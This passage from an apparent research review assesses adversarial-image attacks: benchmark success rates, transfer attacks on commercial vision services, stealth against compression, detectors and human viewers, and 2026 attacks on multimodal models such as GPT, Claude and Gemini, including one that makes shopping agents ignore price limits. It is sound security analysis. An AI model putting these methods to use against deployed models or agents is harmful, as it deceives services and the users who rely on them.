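| Target | Budget | Attack success rate | Average queries |
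|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 per pixel value | 99.7% | 197 |
| Inception-v3 | Euclidean length of 5 | 92.2% | 1,100 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 per pixel value | 100% | 73 |
| ResNet-50 | Euclidean length of 5 | 99.3% | 616 |

Changing each of Inception-v3's 268,203 input values by 0.05 gives a total change with a Euclidean length of about 26, so the per-pixel budget allows a change about five times as long as the Euclidean budget does. On the same network, the prior-guided method of Cheng and colleagues succeeded on 98.1% of images with an average of 745 queries, compared with 92.2% and 1,100 for Square Attack, but its Euclidean budget was 16.4, more than three times Square Attack's.

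Transfer attacks are at least as sensitive to the budget. Suya and colleagues found that, with a large enough budget, nearly all the attacks they tested approached 100% success on ordinary networks, but the success rate could fall below 60% when the budget was halved to 8 brightness levels. The same reduction cut the success rate of Liu and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o by almost half.

### A common benchmark for transfer attacks

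The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues removes many of these differences by using the same images and the same budget of 16 levels for every attack. It covers eight ordinary networks, including the usual ResNet-50 surrogate, and five defended ones. The best untargeted attack (OPS) succeeded on an average of 91.2% of images across all 13 networks, compared with 38.3% for the standard momentum attack. The median was 53% among the 46 attacks that change the gradient calculation or transform the image.

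These averages include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. Excluding the surrogate, the momentum attack succeeded on 34% of images against ordinary networks and 32% against defended ones, while OPS succeeded on 96% and 82%.

A closer look at the defended networks shows that some of these successes are probably not due to the attacks:

| Defence | Plain repeated steps, any wrong answer | OPS, any wrong answer | L2T, chosen answer | OPS, chosen answer |
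|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40% | 61% | 0% | 45% |
| Randomized smoothing (a vote over noisy copies) | 26% | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| Denoising network (HGD) | 6% | 98% | 87% | 70% |
| Learned purifier (NRP) | 42% | 93% | 3% | 49% |
| Diffusion purifier (DiffPure) | 9% | 89% | 3% | 39% |

Against the network with adversarial training, all 27 gradient-based attacks had success rates between 39% and 50%. Such different attacks are unlikely to all work about equally well. Networks trained this way make many mistakes on unaltered images, and the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success. Most of the plain attack's 40% success rate may therefore come from images the network would have misclassified anyway.

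Targeted tests largely avoid this problem, because an ordinary mistake rarely produces the attacker's chosen label. Of the 25 targeted methods with results in the benchmark, 23 succeeded on less than 4% of images against every defence except the denoising network. OPS was an exception. It did better against these defences than against ordinary networks, where it averaged 24%. Its changes have to work under many random operations, which may help them survive noise and purification.

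The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the attack method. A method called DRA first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect how real images are distributed. Across the 13 networks, attacks built on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 succeeded on 86% of images on average, compared with 38% for the momentum attack built on the original version.

Some newer attacks did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM averaged 53%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36% and 40%. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

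### Commercial image-recognition services

In a benchmark, researchers can still choose targets similar to the surrogate. Mao, Fu and colleagues (*Transfer Attacks Revisited*, 2022) tested attacks on services whose networks and training data they did not know: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. They used 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, and made 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification.

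Scoring the answers was difficult because a service returns several labels at once and might label a baseball "sports" or "sphere". The researchers listed the acceptable labels for each object by hand and ignored labels with low confidence. They counted an error when no acceptable label remained, and a match when the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

| Service | Average error rate | Average match rate |
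|---|---|---|
| Google | 23% | 10% |
| Baidu | 19% | 3% |
| AWS | 7% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 6% | 10% |

These are averages for object recognition with ResNet surrogates. They may include images that the service would have got wrong anyway, and a match counted even if the service also returned the correct label. For gender classification, average error rates were between 3% and 12% on the three services that offered it.

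The rates are far below the 84% to 96% that Papernot and colleagues reported in 2016, but their targets were simple models that they had trained themselves and could query to build a surrogate. Mao and colleagues attacked the companies' own models without using queries to improve the attack.

An attacker who chose the surrogate and attack method well could cause higher error rates than the averages. In a separate test with VGG surrogates, the researchers' statistical model implies that the one-step sign attack generated on VGG-16 would produce error rates of about 29% to 45%, depending on the service.

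Several laboratory findings did not carry over to the services:

| Laboratory finding | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than many-step attacks | Held |
| Simpler surrogates work better | Not for object recognition, where VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper versions |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | No family was best throughout |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two logits improves transfer | Not reliably |
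| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Match rates were low but clearly above zero |

The result on simpler surrogates does not directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who varied regularisation and not the number of layers.

One-step attacks may have done well partly because they changed the images more. Across the attacks, the average Euclidean length of the change correlated with the error rate at more than 0.8. To test this, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, repeating this up to 1,000 times until the result fooled a surrogate. These images caused errors in 39% of attempts on Google, 37% on Baidu, 25% on Alibaba and 17% on AWS.

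This crude method did better than many gradient attacks with the same per-pixel limit. The surrogate was used only to filter the noise, and a comparison with unfiltered noise would show whether the filtering helped. A change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, which is easy to see when it affects every pixel.

### Compression, detectors and human viewers

In many studies, the target receives the altered image exactly as the attack produced it. In practice, a website may compress the image, a detector may screen it and a person may look at it. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested four score-based attacks against all three. The attacks had to make a network classify cats as dogs. The network was a ResNet152V2 that the researchers ran as a stand-in for a commercial service.

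SimBA changes individual pixels, while SimBA-DCT changes broader wave patterns. ECLIPSE, the team's own attack, smooths its estimated gradient and uses a surrogate to decide which parts of the image to change.

| Attack | Little or no confidence lost after JPEG compression | Detector's AUC | Viewers who saw no change or only a slight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 19% | 0.50 | 63% |
| SimBA | 2% | 0.63 | 27% |
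| SimBA-DCT | 1% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Square Attack | 15% | 0.96 | 9% |

The detector checked each image for unusual frequencies. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random normal image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The paper's headline result is that 89% of ECLIPSE examples remained successful after compression, but that figure counts every image whose score for "dog" fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as this score passes 0.5, so an image counted as a success could end up near 0.2 and no longer be classified as a dog. The 19% in the table counts only images whose score fell by less than 0.05. The share that still fooled the network is probably between the two figures. An attacker could raise that share by compressing the image during the search or by continuing until the score is well above 0.5.

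The human test had 127 participants, probably mostly students. It used changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, a common budget in tests of query attacks, but more than half of the participants rated Square Attack's changes as "very much visible". Square Attack is one of the standard methods for testing defences, and its high success rates at this budget are weak evidence of how well attacks work when they must escape notice. However, the survey asked people to look for alterations, which users of a website rarely do.

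ECLIPSE has the best balance of the four, but it needed a median of 8,125 queries. Stateful detectors such as Lee and colleagues' usually identify an attack within a few dozen queries, so ECLIPSE would also have to evade them.

### Commercial models in 2026

Researchers now test transfer attacks mainly on commercial models that accept both images and text, usually by trying to make the model describe an altered image as a different picture. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 image pairs per model. The strongest earlier method averaged about 45%.

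Such rates depend on how similar the two descriptions have to be, as M-Attack's results on GPT-5.4 showed. A third study adds a stricter threshold:

| Similarity required, from 0 to 1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% |

The last figure comes from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). The threshold probably explains most of the drop, though the studies may differ in other ways. At a threshold of 0.9, the paper's own stronger attack succeeded on 3% to 5% of images for GPT and Gemini models and 12% to 15% for Claude models. Versions that reason before answering were about as vulnerable as the standard versions.

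Newer models are not consistently safer. The best attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* did much worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but its success rate rose from 69% of images on Claude 4.6 to 77% on Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a simpler test, asking models whether an altered picture and caption matched, and found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models.

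The attack in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* aims to make shopping agents ignore price limits. This is closer to practical harm than a wrong description, which is not harmful in itself.

### Laboratory tests and live services

Surrogate gradients have the strongest evidence from live services. For many other proxies, the evidence comes from a laboratory or a simulation:

| Proxy signal | Where researchers tested it |
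|---|---|
| Gradient of a surrogate model | Live commercial services |
| Labels used to train a surrogate | Models hosted by three companies |
| Training loss reported to customers | A commercial fine-tuning service |
| Time an object detector spends merging boxes | The researchers' own detector, with part of the measurement repeated over a web connection |
| Running time or electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller | Real chips in a laboratory |
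| Power use of a memory crossbar | Simulation |
| Radio acknowledgements | Simulation |
| Surrogate forecasts of electricity demand | Real demand data and a simulated grid |

A live test can show things that a laboratory test can't, such as whether the attack works on an unknown model. But researchers usually send images straight to the service, while an attacker may have to send them through another company's website or app, which could resize, compress or screen them first.

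### What real attackers do

Success on a live service does not show that criminals use the method. Suya and colleagues cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2023), an analysis of real-world attacks. According to that analysis, attackers prefer effective methods that take little effort and are easy to automate, and what matters is the total effort needed to complete an attack.

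Query counts leave out much of that effort. Coqueret and colleagues needed an open copy of the target device and 1.9 million recordings before they could attack the real one. An attacker who can get past the same system more simply has little reason to do this. Filtered random noise is one simpler method, and it worked better on commercial services than many attacks that compute gradients.

A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try many different images. At the 6% average for Alibaba, about one in 16 images would succeed, and at the 23% for Google, about one in four. Katzir and Elovici's results suggest that repeated attempts help less when one particular image has to work.

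A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that nobody uses these attacks. Suppose a service classifies a million images a day with 95% accuracy. It makes 50,000 ordinary mistakes, and 100 successful adversarial examples would add only 0.2%. Unless someone examined those images, the attack would look like normal error. Companies may also not disclose the incidents they discover.

The absence of incidents is better evidence that an attack is rare when the attack leaves traces. A search that sends thousands of similar images should show up in a service's logs, so a company that checks its logs and finds none has good evidence that few people are trying this. The same check would miss a transfer attack that submits one image, or an observer who only listens to radio acknowledgements.

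Even reliable evidence that attackers don't use these methods would not show that the methods fail, because attackers may have easier options. They could turn to adversarial examples if defenders closed those off.
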